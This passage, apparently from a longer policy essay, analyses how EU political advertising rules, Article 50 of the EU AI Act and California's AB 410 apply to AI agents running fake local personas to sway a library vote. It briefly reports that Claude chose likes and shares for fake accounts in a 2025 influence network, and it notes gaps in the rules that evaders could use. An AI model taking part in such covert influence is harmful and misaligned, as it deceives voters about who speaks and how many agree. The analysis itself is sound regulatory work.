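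The regulation doesn't cover most free posts. It exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and a platform that hosts a post without charge isn't providing an advertising service. The invented residents would pretend to be expressing personal opinions. On a plain reading, though, a firm that the developer paid to run them would be providing political advertising and would have to label every post with the developer's name. If the labels were missing, an authority that found the firm could act without proving that any post was false.

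### Meta and Google leave the market

Google decided in 2024 to stop carrying political adverts in the EU. Meta announced in 2025 that it would do the same that October and blamed the EU, according to the Wikipedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Critics of the EU's political advertising rules had complained of broad definitions and a lack of technical guidance. The Commission published its guidance two days before the rules took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

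The withdrawal restricts honest campaigners more than deceptive ones. In an EU town, the library volunteer could no longer buy her $40 advert on Facebook, even if she labelled it carefully, while the developer's residents could keep posting for free. Some operators do lose a useful channel, including the people behind the International Burke Institute. But Meta can enforce its ban only when it recognises an advert as political.

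### Who must disclose AI under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of Article 50 unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the marking duty now applies to them too.

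These are the duties relevant to political messages. Each also has an exception for police work that the law authorises.

| Who | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of an AI system that interacts with people | Design it to tell them, by the first interaction, that it is AI | The person could hardly fail to realise |
| Supplier of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing |
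| Professional user who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | Lighter rules for art and satire |
| Professional user who publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Disclose that AI produced it | A person has reviewed it, and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

The AI Act never uses the word "agent". The European Commission considered adding rules on agents through the Omnibus but decided against it, as Conventus Law noted. Instead, it covered them in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines state that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with people. They explicitly include bots on social networks.

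If every agent did this, the forty residents would have to introduce themselves as the developer's software. The guidelines also suggest that an agent could prove its identity and authorisations with credentials from an EU digital wallet. These resemble the delegation tokens South and colleagues proposed, but the guidelines don't require such credentials or limit what an agent may do.

The EU's labelling rules leave a significant gap for likes and shares. The Commission decided that suppliers don't have to mark web requests or browser actions, because people don't perceive them directly. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* had argued for marking them, since people could mistake automated likes for genuine opinion. Under the Commission's guidelines, the likes and shares that Claude chose for fake accounts in the 2025 network would not need a mark. GovAI also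 conceded that labels could lose their value if most online content came from AI.

The exception for human review applies only if the reviewer understands the subject and checks the facts. A volunteer who approved 2,000 messages without doing this would not meet the standard. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility. Private letters don't count as published text, but an agent that sent them itself would still have to say that it was AI.

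People using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label what they publish. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content have no labelling duty under the act either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels.

The disclosure rule does not cover an open-weight model on its own, but a company that builds an agent from one and puts it into service under its own name becomes a supplier. The company must then build in disclosure, even though it may want to deceive people. Regulators can fine it if they are able to enforce the law against it, but the rule will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

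The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A small influence firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €30,000, which it might treat as a business cost.

Suppliers and professional users can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google has signed it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

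### California's bot law

California's law applies only to a person who uses a bot to communicate online with someone in the state and intends to mislead the recipient about the bot's artificial identity. The person must also be knowingly deceiving the recipient about the message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosing the bot avoids liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025).

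The definition of a bot leaves room for evasion. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) summarises it as an automated account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts don't come from a person. If an employee of the developer wrote a third of each resident's posts, the accounts might not qualify. The law also doesn't require permission limits, approvals or logs.

A bill to widen it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025, and the legislative session ended a year later. The bill would have let officials seek court orders and penalties of $1,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 410*. If the forty residents each posted five times a day for the nine days before the library vote, they would produce 1,800 posts. The penalty could be $40,000 if each account counted as one violation, or $1.8 million if each post did.

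*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the AI bills California's legislature passed in 2026 cover transparency and chatbots, among other subjects, and increasingly focus on employment decisions and consumer-facing services.

### Free speech and anonymity

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax and left her name off some of them. The state fined her $100. In 1995 the US Supreme Court overturned the fine and held that the Constitution protects anonymous campaign leaflets like hers. A council employee who opposes a library levy might also have reason to stay anonymous, and might use AI to write or post a message against it.

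Defenders of bot laws can reply that an account can disclose that it is automated without naming its owner. This is a good defence of California's law, which requires only that disclosure, but a weaker defence of the Commission's guidelines, which would have an agent identify the person behind it. The number-plate system that Chan, Wei and colleagues described might be a compromise, since it would keep the owner's name from readers.

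Anonymity also differs from inventing supporters. McIntyre's readers could see that her leaflet was unsigned, but posts by forty invented residents would mislead readers about how many neighbours agreed.

Some groups have warned that the EU's advertising rules may discourage speech on subjects such as abortion or domestic violence when a law on them is under discussion. The regulation exempts personal opinions and editorial content, and it doesn't restrict what an advert claims. But those exemptions do little for a charity that needs to advertise on these subjects to reach people, especially now that Meta and Google won't run such adverts.

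Enforcement can also threaten anonymity, because an investigator may have to identify an account's owner to find out whether the account is a bot. California's intent requirements protect people from liability for honest mistakes, but they also make deceivers harder to prosecute. If the forty residents made only true statements about the library's budget, the developer could argue that nobody was deceived about the content.

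Caller ID law avoids that problem because a violation depends on a false number and the caller's intent, not on the message's content. Legislators could write a similar rule for accounts, penalising anyone who uses invented people to influence a vote, regardless of whether the posts are true or whether a person or an agent writes them. The rule would cover the developer's forty invented residents but not McIntyre's unsigned leaflets. It would need exceptions for satire and ordinary pseudonyms.
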